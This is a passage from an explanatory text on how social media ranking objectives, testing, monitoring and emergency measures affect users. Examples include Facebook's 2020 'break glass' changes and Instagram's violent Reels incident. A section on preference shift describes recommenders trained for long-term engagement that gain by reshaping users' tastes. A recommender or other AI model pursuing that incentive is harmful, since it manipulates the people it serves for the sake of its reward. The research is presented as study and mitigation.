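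A survey term changes the ranking only if its weight is large enough. With the original reply weight of 10, post B leads post A by 0.16. Suppose 40% of readers would say A was worth seeing, and 25% would say the same of B. Each unit of survey weight then narrows B's lead by 0.15, so a weight of 1.1 is enough to put A first. With a weight of 0.1, the company could truthfully announce that it ranks by user satisfaction, but B would still rank first.

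### Quality and diversity

A company can also reward qualities that matter to people other than the reader, such as accuracy or civility. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) proposed turning measures that social scientists already use in surveys into terms of the score. The ten-day experiment that reordered hostile political posts on X did this with a measure of antidemocratic attitudes and partisan hostility.

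Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran this experiment in the summer of 2024 and reported it in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and counted it as hostile if it expressed at least four. Hostile posts made up about a tenth of the average feed.

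After three days without any change, the researchers moved hostile posts down the feed for some people for a week, which cut exposure to such posts by 91%. For others they added hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23%. On a 100-degree scale, people shown fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a comparison group whose feeds stayed the same, while those shown more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans, and about three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their use of X.

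Chenyan Jia, who worked on both projects, told Northeastern Global News that the team did not remove any posts from people's feeds because doing so might have raised concerns about censorship (*New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*). Anyone who scrolled far enough could still find the hostile posts.

The researchers found no statistically significant loss of engagement, but their results don't rule one out. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of posts, against 0.74% in the comparison group, and liked 4.15%, against 4.96%. Piccardi and colleagues think any true effect is small. But the repost rate was 38% lower, and the study was too small to show whether this was due to chance. A manager who values gains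 of half a percent would want a much larger test before accepting that the change doesn't reduce engagement.

Diversity terms are meant to keep a few voices or viewpoints from crowding out the rest. Brady's third feed on Bluesky pushed down accounts that posted extremely often, along with posts likely to be toxic, and favoured posts likely to start a constructive conversation. People on this feed saw less outrage than people on the engagement feed, and after the election they enjoyed Bluesky more. Bluesky's users lean left, so the result may not carry over to a network with more political conflict.

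Showing people more varied sources is not enough by itself to change their attitudes. When Meta cut posts from like-minded sources by a third in 2020, people saw more from the other side, but their attitudes stayed the same. The kind of posts people see from the other side seems to matter more than the number.

### Bridging

Bridging means rewarding posts that people on opposite sides both approve of. A ranking system can do this by estimating each side's rating separately and using the lower one as the post's score. Suppose Democrats would give one post 5 out of 5 and Republicans would give it 1, while both would give another post 3. The two posts have the same average, but their bridging scores are 1 and 3, so the second ranks higher. An insult to the other party can raise a post's average, but it is very unlikely to raise its lower rating.

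X uses bridging in Community Notes, which users write to correct posts or add context to them, and Meta has used it as a signal for ranking comments. Unlike a quality score, bridging does not require a company to decide what is true or civil.

Bridging, which rewards posts that opposing groups both rate highly, can penalize valuable posts along with bad ones. A well-documented report of corruption in one party may get a 5 from that party's opponents and a 1 from its supporters, and an insult aimed at the party may get the same ratings. Somebody also has to choose the groups. Democrats and Republicans are an obvious choice in the United States, but a post that both parties like may still be hateful to a small minority that neither represents. Bridging is therefore safer as one term among several than as the whole objective.

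### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, March 2026) describes the largest independent test of such rankings so far. The organizers held a competition for algorithms that might improve relations between political groups, and expert judges helped select three entries. The organizers added two algorithms of their own and tested all five on real Facebook, Reddit and X feeds from September 2024 to February 2025.

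Participants installed a browser extension that sent the first few dozen posts of each feed to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the feed appeared. The researchers randomly assigned two sevenths of the participants to a control group with an unchanged feed, and one seventh to each new ranking. Every feed, including the control group's, went through the server with the same half-second allowance, so slower loading could not explain any differences. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, the sample includes the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and answered at least one survey.

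| Ranking | What it did | Change in polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with signs of compassion, curiosity or reasoning | A fall that could be chance |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | A fall that could be chance |
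| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | A fall that could be chance |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources of varied politics, matched to the reader's interests | −0.044 |

Across all five rankings, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move someone in the middle of a line of 100 people, ranked by polarization, by about one place. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. In the United States, this gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so the reduction reverses roughly two and a half years of growth. Part of the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which some people would not consider an improvement.

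The researchers had planned to examine ten outcomes. If the rankings had done nothing, ten independent tests at the usual 5% level would still give at least one "significant" result about 40% of the time. But four of the five rankings were designed to reduce polarization, and the estimated effects of all five on it are in the same direction. The effect is also close in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found, so it is probably real. The researchers could not establish which of the five rankings works best. They detected no change in well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence, though people became slightly more trusting in general.

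Time spent fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X, although Diverse Approval reduced it there. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team titled its announcement *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. In *Another algorithm is possible*, the psychologist Tom Stafford objects that engagement fell on two of the three platforms, and he is right that the title overstates the result. But on X, outsiders with a browser extension increased time spent and reduced hostility together, which shows that companies have not always found the best available balance between engagement and social harm. The team doesn't know why X was different.

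Users reported a slightly worse experience overall, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The team had not tested its rankings on users in advance, and suggests that news about political opponents may be depressing. Both rankings also added posts from accounts users did not follow. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarization almost as much as Add News without a detectable loss of satisfaction, so it is the most promising of the five for a company to try. It uses software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Jigsaw also helped build the ranking and partly funded that part of the experiment, so an independent replication would be useful.

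Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking. Their extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and with only a few thousand volunteers using it, creators had no reason to change what they wrote. If a whole platform used the ranking, politicians and journalists might write more constructively to reach more people.

Users might also learn to fool the software. The team had meant to reward "nuance" but dropped it after finding that the classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) mostly responded to comment length. If a large platform had used that classifier without noticing the problem, its users would have learned to write long comments. Human readers need to check a quality term regularly, because people start writing for the classifier as soon as it affects who sees their comments.

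### When changing people's tastes pays

As with Oracles, a recommender rewarded for results over months can gain by making people easier to please.

Suppose someone watches ten minutes of woodworking videos a day. If the feed showed furious political videos instead, they would watch only six minutes a day for the first 20 days, but would then be hooked and watch fifteen. Over 100 days the two choices give

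woodworking: 100 × 10 = 1,000 minutes

politics: 20 × 6 + 80 × 15 = 1,320 minutes

A system rewarded for today's viewing would stay with woodworking, because ten is more than six. A system rewarded for total viewing over any period longer than 36 days would choose politics. To do so, it would need only past data in which a certain sequence of videos was followed by more viewing, not a concept of manipulation.

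*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, a 2020 paper by David Krueger and colleagues, describes this problem. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a system changes the people or situations it will later have to deal with. The paper's simulations showed that rewarding a system only for the next reaction may not remove the incentive to change its users. If an outer process trains many versions of a system and keeps those with the best results over time, it can select versions that change their users, even though each version learns only from immediate rewards. Companies do something similar when they test many changes and keep the ones that bring people back. X's one-post formula therefore may not remove that incentive if its staff choose the weights by their effect on long-term use.

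In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and colleagues used simulated users to show that training for long-term engagement could produce a recommender that shifts people's preferences. They proposed using past interactions to estimate how a new recommender would change its users' preferences before its release, and penalizing changes that depart too far from a baseline, such as how tastes would develop under a more neutral recommender. Choosing the baseline is hard because people may welcome some changes, such as coming to like jazz after a music service introduces them to it.

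To test whether a recommender trained on long-term engagement changes users' tastes in ways that increase engagement, a company could randomly assign some users to that system and others to one trained on immediate reactions. The warning sign would be a feed that first shows people posts they like less than the alternatives, followed by a change in taste that makes them engage more with those posts. After some months, the company could give both groups the same varied feed and ask what they enjoyed and whether they were happy with how their habits had changed. If only the first group's tastes had narrowed towards whatever held their attention longest, training on long-term engagement would be the likely cause.

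Public evidence from deployed systems is scarce and mostly indirect. X's algorithm changed some people's opinions and the accounts they followed, but that does not show that the system gained from this. The loop of replies that Epstein and colleagues propose can run without any long-term objective, and they say it still needs testing. Studies found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had earlier suspected YouTube of leading them there step by step. In Brady's experiment, eight weeks of engagement ranking changed how people saw others but not how they themselves reacted to posts.

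Slower shifts are still possible, and a company that trains for long-term satisfaction, as Netflix does with one of its rankers, has more reason to look for them than one that trains for clicks. A large platform could easily run the experiment, but it is practically impossible for anyone else.

### Making "not interested" count

A "not interested" button lets users correct the objective for themselves. But Milli and colleagues cite studies in which people struggled to get the recommendations they said they wanted even with such controls. One reason is the way the score is calculated.

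On X, the score includes the predicted chance that a person will tap the button, and most people rarely tap it, even on posts they dislike. If someone taps it on one in 100 of the posts they don't want, a well-trained model will predict a probability of about 0.01 for such a post, however much the person dislikes it.

Let post B be one of these, with its original lead of 0.16 over post A. With a weight of −5, the prediction lowers B's score by

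5 × 0.01 = 0.05

and B still comes first. With a weight of −40, it lowers the score by 0.40, and B drops well below A. The weight has to be large because the signal is rare, as with reports.

Even a large weight on "not interested" taps has no effect if the model fails to learn from them. A person who watches a dieting video for 40 seconds and then taps "not interested" has given the system conflicting evidence. If the system also records the 40 seconds as successful viewing, the viewing time may outweigh the tap. The sensible rule is to discard the viewing time or count it against the video. The European Commission's finding on TikTok involves the same conflict between the button and viewing time.

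When someone taps a button to reject a post, the system also has to work out whether they were rejecting the author, the subject or only that post. A company can ask them with a second tap and, where the answer is clear, apply a filter like the one for muted keywords. To check whether the button works, staff can compare people who tapped it with similar people who had just seen the same kind of post but didn't tap, and count how many more such posts each group gets over the following month. If the numbers are almost the same, the button has little effect.

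### Who should choose the objective

Companies now choose what their rankings reward, and there are good reasons to leave much of that work to them. They know what each weight does, can test a change on millions of people and can reverse it the same day. Different companies can also try different objectives, so people who dislike one feed can move to another. But advertising pays for most feeds, and the people who set the weights work for businesses that earn more when users stay longer. If a ranking makes a country more hostile, that harm doesn't appear in the company's accounts.

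Users have a claim to choose what the ranking rewards because it is their time and attention. On Bluesky they can already pick feeds that other people have built, and members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are working on GreenEarth, an open-source project that will let users choose or create feeds like the ones in the experiment. This would suit people who want to escape a company's priorities without leaving their friends behind. It would do less for others, because many people never change a default setting, and Milli's results suggest that some would choose feeds that attack their opponents as often as before. People who pick calm feeds would also still be affected by the votes of those who pick angry ones.

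The main argument for giving public bodies a role is that they can act for people who never chose the feed but live with its effects. They can also set rules that apply to all companies at once. A company that gives up some engagement on its own may lose users to a rival, but that risk is smaller if the rival has to do the same.

One of the eight attitudes in Piccardi and colleagues' measure is opposition to cooperation between the parties. This is reasonable for researchers to study, but many honest politicians hold that position. A government that could set the weight on such posts could demote its critics' posts in the name of social harmony.

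It is safer for public bodies to require companies to measure specific harms and act on the findings, while companies set the ranking weights and users can override them in their own feeds. A regulator that asks how a ranking affects teenagers' sleep gets useful information whichever party is in power, without gaining any say over which politicians appear at the top of the feed.

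## Testing changes, watching the live system and stopping harm

A company that has chosen a new ranking weight doesn't yet know how the change will affect people, so it releases the change to a few users, then to more, and watches for problems. Finding faults early limits how many people they reach. Some faults appear only after the change is live for everyone, so the company also needs ways to detect and stop them.

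### Releasing a change in stages

The first step is an offline evaluation, which exposes no users to the change. Engineers run the new ranking on stored records and check how well it predicts what users did. The records contain reactions only to posts that the old ranking showed, so engineers have to correct for that selection. Suppose the old ranking put a certain kind of post at the top of 10% of feeds, more or less at random, and the new one would put it at the top of 50%. Engineers can then count each recorded reaction to those posts five times. This correction doesn't work if the old ranking never showed such posts, because there are no reactions to count. A company should stop at this stage if the new ranking predicts badly for some group, such as teenagers or speakers of a smaller language, or if it ranks posts that reviewers have marked as harmful higher than the old one did.

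Engineers can also simulate the users. In *PolicySim*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that live tests reveal a risk only after deployment, when the damage may be irreversible. They describe a small social network populated by language models, which they trained on data from X and the Chinese network Weibo, first to imitate what a real person did and then to prefer that person's reaction to other plausible ones. The simulated users post, reply, follow and unfollow while the researchers vary what the recommender shows them. But the simulation has only about 1,000 users, so a harm that affects one person in 10,000 has a one in ten chance of occurring in it at all, and simulated users can't experience harms such as lost sleep. Simulation is better at catching gross faults, such as a ranking that makes every argument escalate. If such a fault appears under several different assumptions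 about users, the company should redesign the change before releasing it to anyone.

The next step is a small randomized test, in which perhaps 1% of users get the change for a few weeks and another 1% serve as a comparison. Staff should write down beforehand what they will measure and what results would end the test. They should end it if reports, blocks or late-night use rise beyond the agreed limit, even if engagement has gone up, or if the change has the opposite of its intended effect. With many measures, some alarms will be false, but delaying a change by a few weeks is better than missing a harm and releasing the change to everyone.

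If the test goes well, the company expands the change in steps, say to 5%, 20% and 50% of users, and pauses at each step. Larger groups reveal rarer harms and give creators a reason to adapt to the change. If the harm per user rises as more people get the change, the company should go back a step.

Finally, the company leaves perhaps 5% of users without the change for a year. This holdout group shows effects that build up slowly, and it can cover many changes at once. Suppose a company makes 100 changes in a year and each raises late-night use by 0.05%, too little for most tests to detect. Together they raise it by about 5%:

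1.0005¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.051

If the gap between the holdout group and everyone else keeps widening, the company has reason to withdraw changes that passed every earlier test. But when a change protects people, a holdout deliberately leaves some of them unprotected. A short holdout of adults might be acceptable for a filter against self-harm videos, but a year-long holdout of teenagers would not be.

### How many people it takes to see a rare harm

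A common rule of thumb gives the number of people that a test needs in each group:

n = 16 × p / d²

Here p is the share of people who suffer the harm without the change, and d is the rise the company wants to detect. The 16 comes from accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm and asking for an 80% chance of catching a real effect. Meeting both conditions requires a true difference of about 2.8 times its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation between the groups. For a rare harm, the standard error is about √(2p/n), and 2 × 2.8² is roughly 16.

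Suppose a harm affects 1 user in 10,000 and a change raises it by 10%. Then p is 0.0001, d is 0.00001, and

n = 16 × 0.0001 / 0.00001² = 16,000,000

The company needs 16 million people with the change and 16 million without it, so a service with 30 million users could not run this test.

If a harm affects about 1 in 10,000 users and a change to the recommender raises that rate by 10%, a small test will probably miss the increase. On a service with 200 million users, a 1% test has 2 million people in each group. About 200 people in the comparison group would suffer the harm, and about 220 in the group with the change, but a gap of 20 could easily be chance. The test would reliably detect only a rise of about 28% or more. If the company then releases the change to nearly everyone, the change harms almost 2,000 more people. The company could detect this increase by keeping a holdout group of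 a little over 8 million users, or 4%, who don't get the change. That is enough because the group it is compared with is so large. The company therefore gets its first clear evidence of a rare harm only when almost all its users already have the change.

A company may get an earlier warning by measuring something more common that precedes the harm. If 1 user in 100 gets long, unbroken runs of dieting videos, a test needs only 160,000 people per group to detect a 10% rise in such runs. Staff would also have to know that the runs lead to harm, which they can learn from doctors, complaints and interviews with the people affected. When several well-documented cases point to the same cause, a company shouldn't wait for a test on 16 million people to confirm it.

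### The sleep reminder experiment

In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users, ran a campaign of videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Most of the videos were under 30 seconds long. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses the campaign.

From April 29 to May 6, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users, stopping for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed. The other 90% kept the usual ranking. The researchers followed 100,000 people from each group, all active on the first day.

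During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with boosted reminders than in the control group, and overall use was 2.18% higher. Only 18.5% of the boosted group received a reminder, against 2.3% of the control group, so the boost reached about 16 extra people in every 100. If it affected only those people, their late-night use would have risen by roughly 90%, about six times the average increase. Luo and colleagues estimate 93%. The platform boosted at most one of the roughly 400 videos the average user gets each day.

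The effect outlasted the campaign. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. Overall use stayed about 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. There was no change among people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., or in time spent on live streams, which the boosted ranking doesn't cover. Both results suggest that the experiment worked as designed.

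Luo and colleagues attribute the rise to what they call forced exploration. The recommender's estimates of how much some people liked celebrities were too low, so it rarely showed them celebrity videos and rarely collected data that could correct the estimates. The reminders supplied that data, the system updated its estimates, and its feed became better at holding these people's attention. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games went from 3.92% of recommended videos to about 4.07%. Anime gained too, while videos about books lost about 2.4% of their share. In general, a category gained more if celebrity fans had often received it before the experiment.

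People became more likely to watch what the feed offered in almost every category. This fits a general improvement in the choice of videos better than the idea that the reminders worked as advertisements for celebrities. Advertisements should have increased interest mainly in celebrity videos and similar ones.

The rise in use is much better established than the reason for it. The researchers couldn't look inside the model, so they inferred what it had learned from what it recommended. Celebrity videos gained only 0.6% in share after the campaign, far less than games, which counts against an explanation that starts with celebrities. That explanation also predicts the largest shifts for people whose interest in celebrities the system could not yet estimate with confidence. The estimates lean that way, but the differences between groups are small enough to be due to chance. If late-night feeds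 normally contain more games, part of the shift may come simply from people staying up later. People who stayed up for a week may also just have kept the habit.

### Interventions as training data

Because a recommender learns from how users respond to what it shows them, any intervention also changes its training data. The model gets more data about posts that are boosted and less about posts that are demoted.

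Warning screens can produce misleading evidence about users' interests. Instagram covers some violent videos with a screen that users must tap through. Victoria Bridgeland, a researcher at Flinders University in Australia, told CBS News that people in her studies uncovered such posts at rates as high as 90%. If a recommender counted those taps as interest, the warnings would lead it to recommend more violence.

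A company can mark every view that an intervention caused and leave those views out of the training data. The Chinese platform could have done this with the reminders. It would have lost some information about its users' tastes, but that mattered less than its goal of helping them sleep.

Shared training data also makes tests less accurate. When both groups in an experiment use the same model, reactions from people with the change alter the feeds of people without it, which shrinks the measured difference. For this reason, Luo and colleagues treat their results as lower bounds. The effect was probably small in their experiment, since only 10% of users had the boost. It could be much larger for a 5% holdout group, whose feeds come from a model trained almost entirely on data from people who have the change. The company can train a separate model on the holdout group's own data, but this costs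 money and may give those users a slightly worse feed.

### Feedback that pushes people apart

Control theory offers a way to work out when a feedback loop settles down and when it runs away. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, apply it to a person's opinion on one topic, x, which can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The recommender shows posts with a stance r on the same scale. After each round, the opinion moves part of the way towards the posts:

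next x = (1 − α) × x + α × r

The number α measures how strongly the posts influence the person. A recommender optimized for engagement shows r = 1 to everyone above 0.5 and r = 0 to everyone else.

Take α = 0.1 and two people who almost agree, Ana at 0.52 and Ben at 0.48. After ten rounds their opinions are

Ana: 1 − 0.48 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.83

Ben: 0.48 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.17

The gap between the two opinions has grown from 0.04 to about 0.67. Engineers call the midpoint of such a system unstable, because any small departure from it grows. The two opinions still average 0.5, so staff who watched only the average would not notice the change.

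The company can dampen the loop by mixing in random posts. If one post in five is random, the stance that Ana sees averages

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

and she drifts towards 0.9 instead of 1, unless a run of random posts carries her across the midpoint first. That is a modest improvement, and it costs engagement, because random posts suit her less well. De Pasquale and colleagues found the same trade-off when they simulated 100 users over 30 rounds. They prefer to guarantee each viewpoint a minimum share of the feed and to fill that share with posts that suit the person in other ways. Ana might get an opposing view from a comedian she likes.

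Nobody has measured α for a real feed. The model assumes that people drift towards whatever they see, but Meta's 2020 experiments did not find this drift. It also assumes that people engage most with posts they agree with, although De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that people also engage with posts that enrage them. The example is more useful as a warning about averages than as a forecast of anyone's opinions.

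### What to count on the live system

The usual measure of harm in a live feed is prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. In Meta's example, a prevalence of 0.20% means 20 such views in every 10,000. Meta estimates prevalence from samples, and for the rarest violations it often finds too few cases to give more than an upper limit. If reviewers found none in a sample of 10,000 views, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000.

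Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* reports that violent and graphic content accounted for 20–21 of every 10,000 views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, up from 15–16 two quarters earlier. On Instagram, it rose from 9–10 to 14–15. Meta attributes both increases to real-world events. Facebook's figure was about 6 per 10,000 before Meta changed its moderation policies in early 2025, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

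Violence on Facebook appears to have more than tripled in these figures, but Meta also changed how it measured. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* attributed an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to better measurement, with no increase in actual views. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* attributed increases in several categories, including violent content, largely to changes in how Meta trained its reviewers and had them label posts. A company can keep its figures comparable by having reviewers label a small sample under both the old and new rules.

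Prevalence is also an average over views, so it can hide how much violence particular people see. Suppose everyone gets 400 videos a day and 20 in every 10,000 views are violent. If the violent videos are spread evenly, each person sees one on most days. If they all go to 1% of users, each of them sees 80 a day and nobody else sees any. Staff should also count the people who see more than, say, 20 violent videos in a day, with a separate count for teenagers.

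Harmful content can reach many people even when it makes up a small share of views and is spread evenly across users. If 10 in every 10,000 views are of violent videos, someone who views 400 videos a day has about a one in three chance of seeing at least one violent video that day. In a 2020 internal survey by Meta, about 12% of Instagram users reported seeing graphic content, according to a legal complaint that CBS News cites.

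Every model update can increase harm. Before an update, engineers can run the old and new models on the same fixed set of requests and look for posts whose ranking has changed sharply. After the update, they can compare the harm figures with those from the days before it. They should also check that the safety measures still work as they did under the old model.

### Facebook's demotion failure

Facebook relies heavily on demotion for posts that may be harmful but don't clearly break its rules. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) describes a failure of this system, based on an internal report. In October 2021, engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed. The system was widely distributing posts it should have demoted, from accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading false claims. These accounts' views rose by as much as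 30% worldwide.

The system also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The engineers couldn't find the cause at first. The surge faded after a few weeks and then returned several times, until they fixed the bug on March 11, 2022. The bug dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021.

According to the internal report, the failure exposed up to half of all feed views to potential "integrity risks". This does not mean that half the views were of harmful posts. Joe Osborne, a spokesman for Meta, said the company had found inconsistencies on five occasions, which coincided with small, temporary increases in its internal measures and had no meaningful long-term effect. He also said only a very small number of posts were eligible for demotion. Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*, complained that Osborne gave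 no data for this. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a 30% rise for a few accounts can be tiny compared with the whole feed. Without the number of views, outsiders can't judge how much harm the bug did.

Facebook's monitoring detected the problem, but the repair took five months. A daily comparison of posts marked for demotion with similar unmarked posts might have shortened the search for the bug, because it would have shown directly when demotion stopped working. Facebook could also have kept the repeat offenders' posts out of the candidate pool until it found the bug. Such a backup is useful because it doesn't depend on the code that failed.

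### Emergency steps, from mildest to strongest

When monitoring reveals a serious harm, staff can choose among several ways to stop it.

| Step | What it can stop | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an item | One post and its copies | Some removals are mistakes, and similar posts stay up |
| Demote | A kind of post | Harmless posts lose readers too, often without their authors knowing |
| Switch off a feature | Everything that reaches people through that feature | Harmless uses stop as well |
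| Roll back the model | Faults that arrived with the new model | The old model handles fresh posts badly, and older faults remain |
| Show a non-personalized feed | Faults in the predictions about each user | People see more posts that don't interest them, and often more spam |
| Halt the service | Everything | People lose messages, sales and news, and some move to other apps |

Removing a post is the mildest step for the feed as a whole, but not for the person who posted it. In its report for the third quarter of 2025, Meta said that about one removal in ten was a mistake. A company that removes posts on weaker evidence than usual in an emergency will make more of these mistakes.

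Demotion lets a company act on weaker evidence because it is a smaller penalty than removal. During the 2020 US election, Facebook used "proportional demotion", which matched the penalty to the software's confidence. A post with a 5% chance of breaking the rules lost 5% of its distribution, and a post with an 80% chance lost 80%. Suppose 1,000 posts would each get 1,000 views and each has a 5% chance of being harmful. Demoting them by 5% removes 2,500 harmful views and 47,500 harmless ones. If each post instead has an 80% chance of being harmful, demoting them by 80% removes 640,000 harmful views and 160,000 harmless ones. Jackson (2024) reports in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* that proportional demotion was highly effective, but that Facebook could catch most of the harmful posts only by acting on low-confidence predictions. Executives hesitated to do so and gradually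 gave in.

A platform can switch off a feature without judging individual posts. In the last days before the 2020 election, Instagram removed the "recent" tab from its hashtag pages for American users to slow the spread of false claims, and restored it in early December, according to The Markup (2020). Facebook also stopped recommending political groups. Removing the "recent" tab also affected people who used it for unrelated purposes, such as following a storm.

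Rolling back a model helps only if the new model introduced the fault. In October 2021, returning to the previous month's model would probably not have fixed Facebook's demotion bug, which was already two years old. Like any reset, a rollback also doesn't undo the effects on users.

A non-personalized feed might list posts newest first or show everyone the same popular ones. Staff need to keep the spam and violence filters on when they make the switch, or they may replace one set of bad posts with another. People will also use the feed less. Luo and colleagues put the drop in use at 20% to 50% in earlier experiments that switched people to a chronological feed or had them leave Facebook. A full halt makes sense if harm is severe and spreading and nobody knows the cause, but that may also be when people most need the service's messages and news.

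Staff don't have to try the steps in order. If they don't understand a fast-moving fault, they can start with a strong step and relax it as they learn more.

### Instagram's violent Reels

On February 26, 2025, Reels, Instagram's short-video feed, showed people around the world one violent video after another. *Instagram 'Error' Turned Reels Into Neverending Scroll of Murder, Gore, and Violence*, a 404 Media article, quotes a reader who said his feed of "typically dogs and bikes" had filled with videos of people getting killed. According to NBC Connecticut, some users reported seeing such videos even with Instagram's "Sensitive Content Control" at its strictest setting.

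On February 27, Meta apologized for an error that had caused Instagram to recommend violent videos on Reels, and said it had fixed it. Complaints had begun the day before, according to Duffy's *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels*. Meta denied that its newly relaxed moderation was responsible, but didn't disclose the cause or how many people the error had affected. Many of the videos carried a "sensitive content" label, so Instagram's software had already flagged them. The fault was probably in a later step that should have kept labelled videos out of recommendations.

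Instagram had good reason to take a strong step at once and look for the cause afterwards. It could have stopped recommending videos from accounts that people didn't follow, or at least all videos with the label. The delay also had lasting effects. Matthew Furman, a student who runs more than 40 pages of violent videos, told CBS News that posts from months earlier suddenly went viral and that he gained about 200,000 followers that day. Those followers could go on seeing his videos in their feeds after Instagram fixed the error. For a thorough repair, Instagram would also have needed to ask people whether they wanted to keep following the accounts they had followed during the incident.

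### The "break glass" measures of 2020

Facebook made 63 emergency changes around the 2020 election, which it called "break glass" measures after the sign on a fire alarm. A draft staff report for the US House of Representatives' January 6th Select Committee (2023) describes twelve of them in detail. The committee investigated the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol by supporters of Donald Trump, who were trying to stop Congress from confirming Joe Biden's victory.

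| Measure | On | Off | After January 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demote likely incitement to violence in proportion to confidence | October 26 | December 3 | On again until January 25 |
| Demote posts with phrases about voter fraud | November 5 | November 30 | On again for two new rumours, until January 30 |
| Demote low-quality news sources and boost high-quality ones | November 7 | In steps, December 1–10 | On again from January 13 to February 16 |
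| Freeze comments in groups with much hateful or violent commenting | October | December 1 | On again until January 29 |
| Stop recommending groups less than 21 days old | October 4 | Stayed on | Stayed on |

Facebook set December 8 as its target for lifting the measures because its figures for violent incitement had returned to pre-election levels. It lifted at least 34 of the 63. Staff switched off three of them too early by mistake, including the freeze on comments. When an employee noticed, the company decided restoring them wasn't "worth the risk". Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Facebook to keep its protections until Georgia's Senate runoff on January 5. The company declined, saying the measures were for national events.

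On January 6, reports of posts inciting violence came in at about seven times the hourly rate of the week before, according to Good Morning America's *Facebook whistleblower documents offer new revelations about Jan. 6 response*. Facebook then turned many of the measures back on.

Samidh Chakrabarti, whose team had built the measures, accused his superior Guy Rosen of "prioritizing PR Risk over social harm". Chakrabarti had proposed a working group on the flood of posts denying the election result. He said Rosen refused because studying the problem would create an expectation that the company would act. In *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, Rosen (2021) replied to critics that Facebook had lifted some measures gradually as the warning signs subsided and kept many others until the inauguration. He called it "absurd" to blame the attack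 on how the company handled one part of its election work, and placed the responsibility on those who broke the law and those who incited them.

Rosen is right that nobody has shown the measures would have prevented the attack. Its organizers also used other sites, and Trump had called people to Washington himself. But the fall in incitement was weak evidence that Facebook could safely lift the measures, because the measures may have caused it. Facebook could have tested this by lifting each measure for a random half of its groups and comparing the halves for a week. If it did, it hasn't published the findings. It could also have set the measures to end after Congress confirmed the election result, since it knew that date months ahead.

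Keeping the measures also had drawbacks. Deccan Herald reported that the boost for high-quality news sent more traffic to CNN, NPR and The New York Times. A company that shifts readers between news outlets by its own quality score has a lot of power over the press. Jackson, who helped write the draft staff report, says that Facebook lifted some restrictions on groups after an internal study found that the restrictions reduced harm but greatly slowed the groups' growth. Bagchi and colleagues nevertheless suggest that a feed that limits misinformation might be worth keeping outside election periods as well.

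Facebook became less prepared to act when it broke up the team that had built the measures. On December 2, 2020, while it was still lifting the measures, it announced that it would divide Chakrabarti's team among several others. In August 2022, after leaving the company, Chakrabarti noted that Meta's plans for that year's congressional elections didn't mention temporary ranking changes, and called this "a big step backwards from 2020", according to Accountable Tech's *Facebook Election Backsliding*.

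## Auditing a recommender from outside the company

Much of what the public knows about Facebook's emergency measures comes from leaked documents and a congressional investigation, both after the election. To learn sooner what a recommender is doing, outsiders have to audit it. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a study of advertising to minors on TikTok, describes an algorithmic audit as a systematic assessment of how a system may harm people's rights and interests, and of the features that cause the harm. An auditor starts with a question, such as whether TikTok shows more dieting videos to 14-year-olds than to adults, and then chooses how to collect evidence.

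| Method | What it can prove | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test accounts | The system responds differently to two kinds of user | Programming, and repairs when the app changes | Too few accounts, which don't behave like people |
| Data donated by users | What some real people watched | Recruiting volunteers and protecting their data | Volunteers are unusual, and the files may omit posts they skipped |
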